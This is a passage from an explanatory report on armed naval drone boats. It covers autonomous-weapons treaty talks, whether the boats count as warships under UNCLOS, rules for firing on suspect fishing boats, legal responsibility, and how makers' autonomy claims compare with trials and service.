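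Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. One diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility", which seems fair. The group now has a deadline, which is an improvement, but any state can still block any agreement.

A CCW protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it. Even if the group finished on time at the end of 2028, the rules could hardly apply before the second half of 2029, and armed surface drones are already at sea. Israel or the United States could allow the protocol to be adopted and then decline to join it.

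### The case for a treaty

Supporters argue that the laws of war assume that a person looks at a situation and decides. A commander must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The commander of a boat that searches for targets can try to follow the law and still lack the information to do so.

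A treaty could also set the minimum standard that the national policies lack. Many supporters want a two-tier treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand or predict, and those designed or used to target people. For the rest, it recommends limiting what they target and where, for how long and in what situations they are used. It would also require people to supervise them and be able to intervene.

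These recommendations would settle more about the three weapons than any of the national texts. The single-target gun would remain legal because a person selects the target. The line gun would be illegal wherever civilians might cross the line, and it would break a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, since a speedboat is not. The searching boat might comply with that rule if it attacked only warships, but without a link nobody could supervise it or call it off.

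Weapons at sea have had such specific rules before. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines requires an unanchored contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. A similar limit for attack boats would be easy to write and would also help fishermen who find one adrift. A clear time limit makes a breach easier to recognise, though it does not guarantee compliance, since warring states broke the 1907 rules.

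Support for a binding instrument is broad. JURIST reported that Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states in favour of one or open to negotiating one. Løvold also cites a poll in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one, and respondents didn't have to weigh a treaty against slower defences or an enemy that refused to sign.

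### The case for existing law

Opponents of a treaty reply that the law already covers these weapons. The UN General Assembly affirmed this in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and treaty supporters agree. A navy that switched on the line gun beside a fishing harbour would be making an illegal, indiscriminate attack, whether a sailor or a program fired the gun. Russia argued at the conference that existing law is enough, and the United States preferred voluntary norms to new prohibitions.

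The better arguments for voluntary norms over a ban are practical. A ban on every weapon able to select a target would prohibit Phalanx, the gun that warships use against incoming missiles, and a crew could die without it. The ban would therefore need exceptions for defence, but these could also cover attack boats, which can defend a port by sinking approaching ships. Voluntary norms are quicker to agree on, and governments can change them as they learn what the technology does well. More accurate weapons may also spare civilians, in which case a badly written ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

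A treaty would also be harder to verify than a limit on missile numbers, because inspectors can't tell by looking at a boat whether its software will wait for human approval. A state that complied could be at a disadvantage against one that signed and cheated. This worries Russia's neighbours, and Ukraine most of all, because Russian jamming gives Ukraine the strongest reason to use boats that can work without a link to an operator.

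The existing-law argument is strongest for the line gun in a busy strait, where nearly everyone can see that the attack would be illegal. It is weaker for a searching boat that recognises warships correctly 98% of the time, in an area with some civilian traffic. Two military lawyers could honestly disagree about that boat, and the general rules set no error rate or time limit that would settle it. National policies could set these figures without a treaty, but those published so far have not.

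The majority could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, so that no single state could veto it. Governments did this for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Britain joined both, Turkey joined only the mine ban, and Israel, Singapore and the United States joined neither. If these states made the same choices again, a strict treaty would bind the Royal Navy but not several other operators of armed drone boats. States that join such a treaty may also leave it, as Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have decided to do with the mine ban because of the threat from Russia.

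## Legal status of the boats and responsibility for their fire

Diplomats wrote the modern law of the sea for ships with sailors aboard, and countries now have to apply it to armed boats with nobody on them. Such a boat's legal rights and immunity depend largely on whether it counts as a warship. Warships have immunity from other countries' authorities and special rights in war, and other vessels lack some or all of these.

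Sovereign immunity means that no other state may board, search or seize the ship. Drones need this protection more than most vessels because a ship with a crane can lift one out of the water. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew took an unarmed American underwater drone from the South China Sea. *Contemporary Legal Challenges Posed by Unmanned Maritime Systems in the Underwater Environment* (Park, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's statement demanding the return of the "sovereign immune vessel". China gave it back five days later.

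In an armed conflict, only warships may lawfully use offensive force, according to Ministry of Defence evidence in the House of Lords' *UNCLOS* (2022), the report of an inquiry into the law of the sea. Warships may also stop and search merchant ships, lay mines and enforce a blockade. Lawyers call these belligerent rights.

If an armed surface drone is a warship, an attack on it may count as an armed attack on the state, which would entitle that state to use force in self-defence. A burst of gunfire at a K3 Scout that cost about £615,000 could then have the same legal effect as one at a frigate.

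### Article 29, element by element

Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, bears external marks of its nationality, is commanded by a commissioned officer on the official service list, and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". Britain, Singapore and Ukraine are parties to the convention. Israel, Turkey and the United States are not, but navies generally accept the definition as customary law.

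The definition goes back to efforts to end privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to rob enemy trade. *From technology to law*, a legal analysis of sea drones, traces it from an 1856 declaration against privateers to a 1907 convention on turning merchant ships into warships. The drafters wanted to keep private gunmen out of naval war, and they assumed that a crew would be aboard.

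A remotely operated boat qualifies fairly easily as a "ship". Commander Caroline Tuckett, then the Royal Navy's lead adviser on international law, told the House of Lords that she had counted 13 definitions of "ship" before she stopped (*UNCLOS*, 2021). The usual ones don't require people aboard. The Singaporean institute RSIS (2024) objects that Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires ships to have a crew. This objection seems weak, because a ship that breaks a crewing rule is normally still a ship.

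Most of the boats also belong to armed forces. Ukraine's Sea Baby is a harder case because a security agency, the Security Service, runs it. Ukraine could argue that the unit operating the boat fights as part of its armed forces.

Paint or a small flag can provide the external marks. They are hard to read on a hull that barely shows above the water, but Article 29 sets no minimum size for them. The Magura that Turkish fishermen found off Çarşıbaşı had Ukrainian markings.

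An officer can command a boat from a distance, since admirals have long commanded ships they were not aboard. The officer must hold a commission, so the officer in charge of a control centre could fill this role, but a conscript at a console could not. Software cannot hold a commission, so a boat that chose its own missions, with no officer responsible for it, would not meet this requirement.

The argument over the boats' legal status is mostly about the requirement that they be manned by a crew under military discipline. MARSEC's operators ashore, including the conscripts, are under military discipline, but a manufacturer's technician who steered the boat would not be. It is disputed whether people on land can "man" a boat.

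### Three readings of the same boat

The US Navy's legal handbook takes the broad view that neither the commander nor the crew has to be aboard. The 2025 edition of the *Newport Manual*, an expert guide to the law of naval warfare, takes the same view. Britain's Ministry of Defence also favours applying Article 29 to uncrewed military vessels because this would put their operators under a system of discipline, according to Marine Technology News' *Uncrewed Boats Are Changing the Way Wars Are Fought at Sea* (2023). The broad view fits the rule's purpose well, since naval operators ashore are no more like privateers than sailors at sea are.

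The broad view is harder to apply to a boat that works alone for long periods. Tuckett described how the experimental boat MADFOX might leave the jetty by remote control and then search an area by itself. It would be odd if the boat stopped being a warship when it began searching and became one again when an operator took over. A warship keeps its immunity when its crew abandons it, which is a reasonable argument for giving the boat a stable status too. But if nobody ever controls the boat, its crew is only nominal.

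Another reading is that the drone is equipment or a weapon of a parent warship, like a torpedo. If a frigate launches the drone, the frigate is using force. The same reasoning applies to boats launched from land, since a coastal battery may fire a missile at an enemy ship even though the missile is not a warship. The *Newport Manual* classes expendable explosive boats such as Ukraine's as weapons. Ukraine's boats therefore do not need warship status to attack Russian warships lawfully.

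On the strictest reading, the boats do not qualify as warships and have no belligerent rights of their own, though a state can still use them as weapons. *From technology to law* accepts a remote commander but argues that "manned" requires a crew physically aboard. *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* also considers warship status unlikely. On the strict reading, a few sailors aboard to work the guns would be enough to give a boat belligerent rights, even if they did not steer it.

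| Status | Immunity from other states | Innocent passage through foreign territorial waters | Attack in war | Search of merchant ships in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warship | Yes | Yes, though some states demand notice or permission | Yes | Yes |
| Government vessel on non-commercial service | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weapon or equipment | Disputed; Britain claims it for state property | No | The state or parent ship may attack with it | Only by a parent warship |

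The broad reading seems better for a gunboat that patrols, hails other vessels and returns to port under naval control, because torpedoes don't do those things. The weapon reading suits a one-way attack boat. As vessels get larger, classing them as equipment will be harder to defend. Britain, for example, wants a prototype uncrewed missile platform in service by 2030, according to UK Defence Journal's *Uncrewed missile ship prototype to join British fleet by 2030*.

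Even with full warship rights, a drone can't search a merchant ship alone. It can order the ship to stop, but a boarding party from another vessel has to climb aboard and read the cargo papers.

A boat's legal classification also matters after a failed attack. The 1907 convention on submarine mines requires torpedoes to become harmless when they miss. If an attack boat is legally like a torpedo, one that drifts into a fishing ground with a live charge seems to violate that rule. *From technology to law* proposes a similar requirement for attack boats, and would apply the convention's one-hour limit for drifting mines to other uncrewed boats that lose contact. If the boat is a warship, the coastal state must consider its immunity before destroying it, although the danger to fishermen would probably justify quick action.

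### The Lords inquiry and the British register

In November 2021, Tuckett told the House of Lords committee, which reported in March 2022, that the navy had registered 23 vessels with some autonomous capability that year, all as government vessels on non-commercial service. They included MADFOX, which had recently tested a missile launcher. Registration gave the boats immunity and rights of passage, and showed other mariners which state was accountable for them.

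The committee called this approach sensible and commended the navy. It also asked the government to watch how other states reacted and to work with partners on common rules. It did not settle whether the boats could be warships.

Registration as a government vessel is enough for trials and peacetime patrols, but according to the ministry, such a vessel has no belligerent rights. Before sending one to attack an enemy, Britain would have to reclassify it as a warship or treat it as a warship's weapon.

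The navy's position has since become clearer. Park, its head of legal services, wrote in slides for a 2026 talk that an uncrewed vessel "can be a warship". The Defence Maritime Regulator's *DSA03* (2025), a list of official definitions, counts unmanned platforms as ships and copies its definition of a warship from Article 29. Its definitions of "commanding officer" and "crew" don't require either to be aboard. These definitions don't rule out a remotely crewed warship, but they don't classify any particular boat as one.

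Under the Ministry of Defence guide, a committee decides whether each new system is a vessel or equipment, based on its physical features and planned use. A vessel on the Defence Shipping Register can fly the White Ensign (the Royal Navy's flag) or the Blue Ensign (used by other government vessels). If the committee classifies a system as equipment, the registrar may leave it off the register.

The United States may give an uncrewed vessel the prefix USS, as it does its crewed warships, if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew operates it, remotely or otherwise. Australia uses the wider category of "naval vessel". *From technology to law* found no public evidence that Ukraine had registered its Maguras as ships. Little public information is available about how Israel, Turkey and Singapore register their uncrewed vessels.

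### A fishing boat that ignores warnings

An armed drone boat's operators must follow the rules on whom they may shoot, whatever the boat's legal status. Suppose a wooden fishing boat in a crowded strait is heading at 12 knots for an anchored tanker 1.2 km away, which it will reach in a little over three minutes. A patrol drone 600 metres away uses its loudhailer and searchlight, but the fishing boat keeps coming.

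In peacetime, the laws of war don't apply, and a fishing boat's failure to answer a call doesn't justify firing on it. The skipper may not have heard the call over the engine. An international tribunal ruled in the 1999 *Saiga* case that officers stopping a ship must first use signals, then measures such as shots across the bow. They may fire at the ship only as a last resort, and must try not to endanger life. A real threat to a tanker's crew could justify firing sooner.

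In war, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians. A military target is an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. A fishing boat packed with explosives is a military target, but on camera it may look identical to a civilian boat carrying fish.

The *San Remo Manual*, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by legal experts, exempts small coastal fishing boats from attack. They must be fishing innocently and obey orders to stop. If one disobeys, an attacker must still meet four conditions before firing:

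- Nobody can feasibly capture the boat or turn it away.
- No other method of control is available.
- The disobedience is serious enough to make the boat a military target, or to make it reasonable to assume that it is one.
- The expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

The fishing boat's failure to answer a loudhailer doesn't meet these conditions by itself. The operator must also take feasible precautions, which means doing what is practical to check the target and limit civilian harm. Relying on a camera makes some checks harder, but others are easier because the drone has no crew at risk. It can approach a possible bomb that the captain of a crewed patrol boat might reasonably refuse to go near. At 25 knots, the drone can cover 600 metres in about 50 seconds, which leaves more than two minutes to look into the fishing boat from close by, where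 it might look 20 times as wide on camera as it does at 1 km.

A navy has a weaker case for shooting to protect the drone than to protect the tanker, because the tanker has a crew and the drone does not. Losing a drone is usually better than killing a fisherman. An enemy could also send several boats at once, hidden among fishing vessels, and the drone could approach only one of them in time.

A fisherman who cuts his boat's engine and raises both hands was never a lawful target. An enemy fighter who does the same may be surrendering, and the drone's operator must not attack him once he has clearly shown that intention and stopped fighting. A ship's crew can also surrender by lowering its flag or taking to the lifeboats. The people on the other vessel cannot know which of these signs the drone's camera can make out.

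The drone can't take prisoners aboard, but this doesn't permit the operator to keep shooting at people who surrender. The drone could keep watch over them until a crewed vessel arrives. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian aerial drones on land and followed them into captivity, so surrendering to a drone through its camera can work when the operator is paying attention, but not if software finishes the attack after the link has failed.

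### Who answers for a wrongful shot

In another case, the skipper never looks up, and the operator mistakes a fishing rod for a rifle, fires and kills him. In war, an honest mistake like this is usually not a war crime, because war crimes require intent or, in some courts, recklessness. A military court might still punish the operator for negligence. In peacetime, the operator could face an ordinary manslaughter charge. It would be much more serious if the operator fired after seeing the raised hands.

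A team leader who orders an unlawful shot is responsible for it, and the gunner can't use the order as a defence if it was plainly illegal. On MARSEC the team leader controls the gun, so the same person may both decide to fire and fire the gun. The second operator, who only steers, would normally not be guilty unless they knowingly helped.

Responsibility becomes harder to assign when software fires the weapon. On a boat like BAE Systems' P38, the operator might approve a lawful target and the tracker might then switch to a fishing boat. The operator would have intended to hit the approved target, and software can't commit a crime.

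Commanders can be guilty if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing war crimes and did nothing to stop or punish them. This rule doesn't fit a faulty tracker, because a program isn't a subordinate in the legal sense. But commanders also answer for their own decisions. An officer who had read reports of the tracker jumping between boats, and still sent the drone into a fishing fleet, could be at fault even if no one else had committed a crime.

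A person aboard with the power to override the software would further complicate responsibility for the boat's fire. Lawfare asks how that power would affect a remote commanding officer's responsibility, particularly if the person is a civilian mariner. The answer probably depends on whether the person aboard had the information and time to intervene.

In Britain, every registered uncrewed vessel must have an "accountable person", whom the Defence Maritime Regulator defines as someone with the power to make safety-related executive decisions. This helps to establish who is responsible for a neglected repair, but it doesn't make the accountable person responsible for a gunner's decision to fire.

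The state's responsibility is simpler than an individual's, because a state answers for what its armed forces do even if no court convicts anyone. In 2012 Italian marines guarding the tanker *Enrica Lexie* shot at an Indian fishing boat that they took for a pirate vessel, killing two fishermen. An international tribunal decided in 2020 that the marines had immunity from prosecution in India but that Italy owed compensation, and Italy paid 100 million rupees. Such a claim should not depend on whether a marine or a program aimed the gun.

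A manufacturer could face a civil claim if a defect caused a death. The victim's family would have to prove the defect, and the navy and the company would hold most of the evidence. American law also often protects a contractor that built equipment to the government's precise specifications and warned of known dangers. A navy can recover money from a supplier under its contract, but this doesn't necessarily help the family.

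A drone's system can record the video, the approval to fire and each command to the gun. This helps investigators, who on a crewed ship often have to rely on a lookout's memory, but only if the navy keeps the record and lets them see it.

### The duty to review weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states studying or developing a new weapon to review whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Tuckett told the Lords that Britain gives new weapons systems a full review of this kind.

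A standard 12.7 mm machine gun would pass a legal review without much trouble. Software that selects, tracks or fires at targets would be harder to assess. Reviewers would need results from tests in conditions like those where the navy plans to use the system, and BAE has not published such results for the P38. A system might be lawful in the open ocean but too unreliable for a harbour, so a review should set limits on use as well as give a verdict.

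The boat's legal status affects what the reviewers examine. If the whole boat is a weapon, its navigation and lost-link behaviour clearly belong in the review. If it is a warship, the ministry might review only the gun and its fire control. Leaving out navigation would be a mistake for an explosive boat, which attacks by steering into its target.

Of the states compared here, only Britain and Ukraine have joined the protocol. The table also shows which states have joined the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

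| State | UNCLOS | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ukraine | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2025 |
| Singapore | Yes | No | No |
| Israel | No | No | No |
| Turkey | No | No | No |
| United States | No | No | No |

Customary law binds all six states, including those outside the protocol. Even for Britain, a shot at another boat falls mainly under customary law, because the protocol's detailed rules on attacks cover fighting at sea only where it may affect civilians or civilian property on land. Customary law requires states to distinguish civilians from military targets. Lawyers disagree about whether it also requires them to review weapons. One argument that it does is that a state can't avoid using unlawful weapons unless it checks them first.

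## Claims of autonomy compared with trials and service

A ministry reviewing a weapon can ask the maker for its test results, but outsiders have to judge armed drone boats from advertisements, official statements and a few public trials. The trials usually demonstrate less autonomy than the makers advertise.

### Who fired the first missile

ULAQ's makers, Ares Shipyard and Meteksan, claimed that when the boat fired a missile in May 2021, a surface drone had done so "for the first time in the world" (Meteksan Defence, *Turkey’s Armed Unmanned Surface Vehicle ‘ULAQ’ Completes Firing Tests*, 2022). This is wrong, because IsraelDefense had already reported in March 2017 that Rafael's Protector had fired several Spike missiles and hit simulated targets.

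Rafael's claim to be first depends on the word "operational", because the US Navy had already fired six Spike missiles from an experimental uncrewed boat off Maryland in October 2012. Rafael can therefore claim only the first firing from a type of uncrewed boat already in naval service.

The Turkish makers' release about the 2021 firing called ULAQ the first armed surface drone with a laser-guided missile system. That may be true, because Protector's Spike missiles find their targets with a camera instead. By January 2022 the companies had dropped the qualification about laser guidance, which made the claim false.

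Neither firing tested autonomy, because Protector was under remote control and ULAQ's operators were in a van. The 2022 release lists "autonomy" among ULAQ's features but doesn't describe anything the software does. If the makers haven't explained what the term covers, no single fact can disprove the claim in the way that an earlier firing disproves a claim to be first.

The other boats' claims vary just as much in how far anyone can check them:

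| Boat | Claim | Who made it | Public evidence | Conditions | Service, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protector | First missile firing from an operational surface drone | Rafael, 2017 | Several Spikes hit simulated targets | Company tests under remote control | Israel decided against full deployment; Singapore now patrols with MARSEC |
| Seagull | Completes missions without a control link | Elbit Systems, 2021 | Announcement only | Not reported | In Israeli service since 2017, in small numbers |
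| ULAQ | First missile fired from a surface drone | Ares and Meteksan, 2022 | Cirit missile hit its target | Stationary target, cleared range, operators in a van | In Turkish service; numbers not public |
| ULAQ Kama | Has a "fully autonomous" mode | Trade report from an arms fair, 2023 | Display of the boat | Exhibition hall | Acceptance unconfirmed |
| Albatros-S | Groups work "independent of central control" | Aselsan | One boat destroyed one target | Arranged test off Mersin | Acceptance unconfirmed |
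| K3 Scout | Helps a force to identify and defeat threats | British government, 2026 | Parachute drop; launch from a warship and recovery | Trials with no reported weapon | 20 delivered; no confirmed operational deployment |
| P38 | Gun fires only at the designated target | BAE Systems, 2026 | Direct hits after a person's approval | Two days of firing, no reported decoys | Company demonstrator |
| MARSEC | Navigates busy waters by itself | Singapore's defence ministry | Long trials, then patrols | Simulated traffic, then real traffic with a safety crew | Uncrewed patrols since January 2025 |
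| Sea Baby | AI helps to tell friend from foe | Security Service of Ukraine, 2025 | Combat record, but the software's share is not public | Crew in a van | In combat |

MARSEC's claim is the best supported, because it concerns navigation and the boat now does on patrol what it did in trials. Sea Baby has far more combat experience, but that experience shows only that the boat and its crew can reach and damage a ship, not how much the software contributed.

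### What the Turkish navy has accepted

The builder normally tests a boat before the navy checks it against the contract and takes ownership. The 2022 ULAQ release covers only the makers' tests of the 12.7 mm gun. ULAQ has since entered Turkish service, but the number of boats the navy accepted, their version and the requirements they had to meet are not public.

The navy was more open about the Marlin, a larger drone from Aselsan and Sefine Shipyard, which it received at a ceremony in January 2024. The Marlin can carry weapons, but its main job is electronic warfare, including jamming an enemy's radar and radios. The delivery is therefore good evidence that the navy uses large surface drones, but it provides very little evidence about who would fire a weapon from one.

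There is less evidence about the explosive boats. In May 2026 Turkey was still planning to buy 100 of them, so it did not yet have a large fleet. The October exercise showed that the navy practises with such boats, but the ones it used may still have belonged to their manufacturers.

The accounts of Turkish trials and exercises do not describe the ULAQ Kama choosing and attacking a target in its "fully autonomous" mode. Until one does, the safest reading of "fully autonomous" is that the boat can follow a route without an operator.

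The navy has little reason to use much autonomy in the job ULAQ was advertised for. Its makers offered the gun version for defending bases and ports, where the boat is usually within a few miles of its control station and the radio link is at its best. An operator can steer and shoot by remote control. The explosive boats need autonomy more because they have to cross open water and attack where an enemy is jamming.

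### The Israeli navy and Protector

In *Israeli Unmanned Surface Vessels Struggle to Gain Navy and Export Traction*, Egozi calls the Israeli-made Protector "combat-proven", but he also quotes an unnamed naval source who said that the results of the Israeli navy's long evaluation "were not enough to go for full deployment". The navy chose crewed boats instead.

Both statements can be true. Arms sellers have no agreed standard for "combat-proven". The term can mean that a boat has fired at an enemy or only that it has patrolled in a war zone, as Singapore's Protectors did in the Persian Gulf. Egozi does not describe a fight in which a Protector took part. A boat can also perform well in combat but not suit a navy that wants to keep vessels at sea for days.

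The naval source's remark is a single anonymous sentence that gives no reason for the disappointing results, which could have come from the hull, the radio link or the software. Egozi's own explanation is mostly about endurance and scale, since the navy concluded that conventional patrol vessels were better at watching the offshore gas fields continuously. He adds that some potential buyers worried about unresolved tactical and legal problems with firing weapons remotely in crowded waters. Although the evaluation is strong evidence that Protector did not win over its home navy, it does little to show that the automation failed.

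The size of Israel's fleet fits Egozi's account. Ynet reported in August 2026 that Israel has ten small surface drones, citing a count by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute. The count does not separate armed boats from unarmed ones. Egozi writes that customers at home and abroad bought very few Seagulls and very few Katanas, a patrol drone from Israel Aerospace Industries. In 2017 Rafael spoke of supplying "a significant number" of Protectors to fleets and civilian bodies around the world, but that phrase is too vague to contradict Egozi.

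Israel has become more interested since then. The navy said in May 2024 that it had deployed autonomous vessels to help protect offshore economic assets. Yaron Sarig, who heads the defence ministry's AI and autonomy programme, has confirmed that investment is rising but hasn't given a budget. One reason is the strain on crewed ships. Ynet reported that the corvette INS Independence spent more than 4,000 hours at sea in 2024, compared with about 1,500 in a normal year. Ten drones would have to average 400 hours each, or about 17 days at sea, to match that. Their actual hours would show whether the navy uses them routinely or is still experimenting with them.

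In September 2026 the navy announced a much bigger ambition, to become a semi-autonomous force and perhaps eventually an almost fully autonomous one, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s Navy is preparing for a future with robot-operated ships*. The navy was using "semi-autonomous" to describe its staffing, whereas the American directive uses the term for weapons. It expects to need more ships but no additional sailors, so it wants fewer people on each ship and eventually close to none.

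At one stage of this plan, sailors would handle only maintenance and safety while machines ran most of the other systems. Those systems might include guns, but in its reported remarks the navy did not say who would authorise fire. A captain could still make every decision to shoot on a ship with ten people aboard and software running the engines, and an officer ashore could do the same for a ship with nobody aboard.

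The navy also said it was ahead of France, Singapore and the Netherlands in using robots and autonomy. On the public evidence, Singapore is ahead, at least in navigation, since its defence ministry has published test figures and the date when uncrewed patrols began. The navy may have good secret evidence for its claim.

### Project Beehive and the Strait of Hormuz

The Royal Navy bought the 20 K3 Scouts through Project Beehive. On 12 May 2026 Britain offered the boats to a planned multinational mission to protect shipping near Iran. They would allow the force to "sense, track, and identify potential threats and defeat them", according to the UK government's *UK to contribute drones, jets and warship to Multinational Mission*. The UK Defence Journal reported "defeat" as "engage", the usual military word for attacking a target.

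The government's sentence is vaguer than that. In it, the multinational force does the defeating, which could mean sending a helicopter to a position that a drone had reported, so the sentence would be true even if the drone carried only cameras.

The K3s were probably unarmed, since Captain Adam Ballard, the officer responsible for Beehive, described weapons as a later addition. In the UK Defence Journal's *Beehive may be another Dreadnought moment*, he said the navy would begin with surveillance alone, then add more sensors, and add "effectors", which include weapons, only after the earlier steps had worked in real conditions. He also said that future spending on digital systems would turn "a really great science experiment" into an armed unit that fights alongside the other services.

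Ballard put the interval between such steps at six to nine months. Ten boats had arrived by 22 May 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Navy* (2026). If the navy started with surveillance then and kept to Ballard's intervals, weapons would follow two steps later, between about May and November 2027. This estimate is rough because an urgent mission could shorten the intervals.

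Other descriptions from 2026 also fit an unarmed boat. In March the minister, Luke Pollard, told Parliament that the design "will allow" sensors and effectors to be added rapidly, according to Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Marine Systems* (2026). Naval News' *UK’s Lyme Bay Continues Preparations for Potential Hormuz Mission* gives the K3s' role in the Hormuz package as intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Singsit (2026), in *UK MoD plays down leak fears over China-linked K3 USV cameras*, called them surveillance vessels.

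There are, however, a few hints that the boats may be armed. In July the Royal Navy (2026) listed "precision strikes" among the K3's possible tasks, but in an article about a trial in which a crew dropped one of the boats from an aircraft by parachute. In June Dee saw a K3 on display with what may have been an anti-drone interceptor in front of it, though an exhibition display is evidence of what the maker hopes to sell. Army Recognition's *UK to deploy Typhoon jets and HMS Dragon destroyer with drone boats* left open whether the boats would be armed, discussing what they could do "if deployed unarmed".

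The boats were also immature when the navy ordered them. The Ministry of Defence's tender notice, *Project Beehive* (2025), asked for technology readiness level 4 or 5 on a nine-point scale. Level 4 usually means that the technology has worked in a laboratory, level 5 that it has worked in realistic surroundings, and level 9 that it has been proven in service. Naval Today's *UK moves forward with Project Beehive, plans 20 new uncrewed surface vessels* (2026) described the boats as developmental platforms. The navy's promise of an "immediate operational capability" is therefore hard to take literally, although the notice set a starting requirement and Kraken's boats may have exceeded it.

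Ballard said commercial satellite links had not performed at sea as advertised, so the navy was working on backup plans for communications. He also said the control stations needed significant rethinking once real operators had tried them. The boats can run AI programs aboard, but he said the aim was only to operate the vessel: "I'm not talking about a lethal autonomous weapon system."

The evidence on deployment is clearer when set out by date:

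- On 12 May the government said that the mission would begin "when conditions allow". The UK Defence Journal called the boats' part in it their first operational deployment.
- On 26 May the support ship Lyme Bay sailed east from Gibraltar with crewed and uncrewed mine-hunting equipment, according to Scott, in *UK readies MCM mission package for Strait of Hormuz*.
- On 23 June a QinetiQ manager told Dee that his company was helping to get the K3s ready for the strait.
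- In October the destroyer HMS Dragon returned to Portsmouth, and Forces News' *HMS Dragon back home after seven months protecting Cyprus* still called the Hormuz mission "proposed".
- On 3 December the navy's first launch and recovery of a K3 from a warship was still a proof-of-concept trial, according to Forces News' *Royal Navy puts Kraken drone boat through first warship launch*.

The K3s had almost certainly not served at Hormuz by November, when the BBC reported that their first operational deployment was expected in the months ahead. The December trial is weaker evidence, because Lyme Bay is an auxiliary and could have carried K3s earlier. The Journal had reported an offer as something that had already happened.

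Britain has other drone boats in the region, which makes confusion likely. Matthew Savill of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research institute in London, told MPs that an experimental mine-hunting system had been working in the Gulf for about a year, according to Forces News' *Gulf left without Royal Navy minehunters*. A statement that the Royal Navy has autonomous boats in the Gulf could therefore be true, but a reader who had seen the May announcement might picture armed K3s.

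### Why claims run ahead of the evidence

Most of the exaggeration requires no false statements, because a company whose software only steers can truthfully call its boat autonomous and leave readers to assume it does more. The Royal Navy said a good deal about autonomy when it announced its K3 purchase, but its main example of recent experience was an exercise in Scotland in which sailors and marines in Portsmouth piloted the boats from 500 miles away.

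Claims also lose their qualifications as people repeat them. The makers themselves dropped "laser-guided" from the ULAQ claim, and "defeat" became "engage" within a single report on the Hormuz package. Headlines have even less room for qualifications such as "under remote control until the final approach".

Demonstrations are scripted for good reasons. Nobody wants a gun with new software to meet an unexpected yacht, so organisers clear the water and put out one target. But such a test can't show that the software chooses well. If there is one object to hit, a program that picks at random is right every time. With k equally likely objects in the water, its chance of being right in all of n runs is:

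(1/k)ⁿ

With two boats to choose from, software picking at random has a 1 in 32 chance of selecting the right one on all five runs. With five boats, the chance falls to 1 in 3,125. A company could therefore prove fairly cheaply that its software can select the right boat, using a few old hulls and a week on a range.

Choosing which trials to publicise adds to the problem. If a system succeeds half the time and the company tries it five times, there is a 97% chance of at least one success, which the company can show in a genuine video. Viewers can't work out the success rate without knowing the results of the other four trials.

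Buyers encourage these claims of autonomy. The head of the Royal Navy, General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, has promised a "new hybrid navy" of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous platforms, according to Breaking Defense's *UK Navy buys 20 USVs to act as unmanned ‘proving ground’*. A company bidding for that money has good reason to call its product autonomous rather than remote-controlled. The British package for Hormuz included £115 million for mine-hunting drones and counter-drone systems, and Israel's navy wants more ships without more sailors. In both countries, "autonomous" suggests a way to get more from a limited budget.

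According to Egozi's account of the Israeli market, the "autonomous" label did not guarantee sales. Israeli companies also had an early start and working boats, but navies still mostly bought crewed ones. The label gets a company noticed, but a navy that has tried a boat for months will judge it on how it performed.

### Reasons to understate autonomy

Governments can also have more automation than they admit, most obviously because of secrecy. The British ministry told Breaking Defense that it would not discuss the K3's specific payloads, citing operational security. In a written answer in July 2026, it refused to comment in detail on the weapons of deployed vessels (UK Parliament, 2026). Israel has military censorship, so the count of ten surface drones could be too low or omit their most sensitive equipment.

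The ministry's refusal to comment doesn't change the likelihood that the boats are armed, because the ministry would refuse whether or not a K3 carried missiles. Its July answer was about the fleet's anti-ship missiles in general, which suggests that it treats refusal as routine. Ballard's description of the work is more informative because he could have stayed silent.

Governments also have a diplomatic motive to understate autonomy. A state can more easily oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons if its own weapons appear to be firmly under human control. Officials can create that impression by describing a system's ordinary mode and leaving out a mode they keep for war. "An operator approves every attack" might accurately describe every exercise so far, even if the software could also attack without approval.

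Companies selling to such governments have the same incentive. BAE's emphasis on a person's approval in the P38 trial suits British policy. Its software might be capable of more than the trial used, but the public evidence neither supports nor excludes this. A brochure can make bold claims about navigation and modest ones about the gun, because customers like boats that steer themselves but dislike weapons that fire on their own.

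Statements that make the speaker's own programme look worse usually deserve more trust. Neither Ballard nor the ministry had anything to gain, he by admitting that satellite links disappoint and the ministry by publishing a low readiness level. Ballard's denial that he was discussing a lethal autonomous weapon is weaker evidence, because a British officer would be expected to say it. It is still believable, because it agrees with the rest of his account and the programme had not yet reached the weapons stage.

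In September 2026 the ministry and the Defence Maritime Regulator were still working out how to regulate and classify uncrewed surface vessels, according to *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026). It would also be odd to have secretly given the K3s autonomous weapons while still deciding what kind of vessel they were, although a navy can arm a boat in an emergency before the paperwork is complete.

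### What an outsider would need to know

A few facts would be enough to judge most of these claims:

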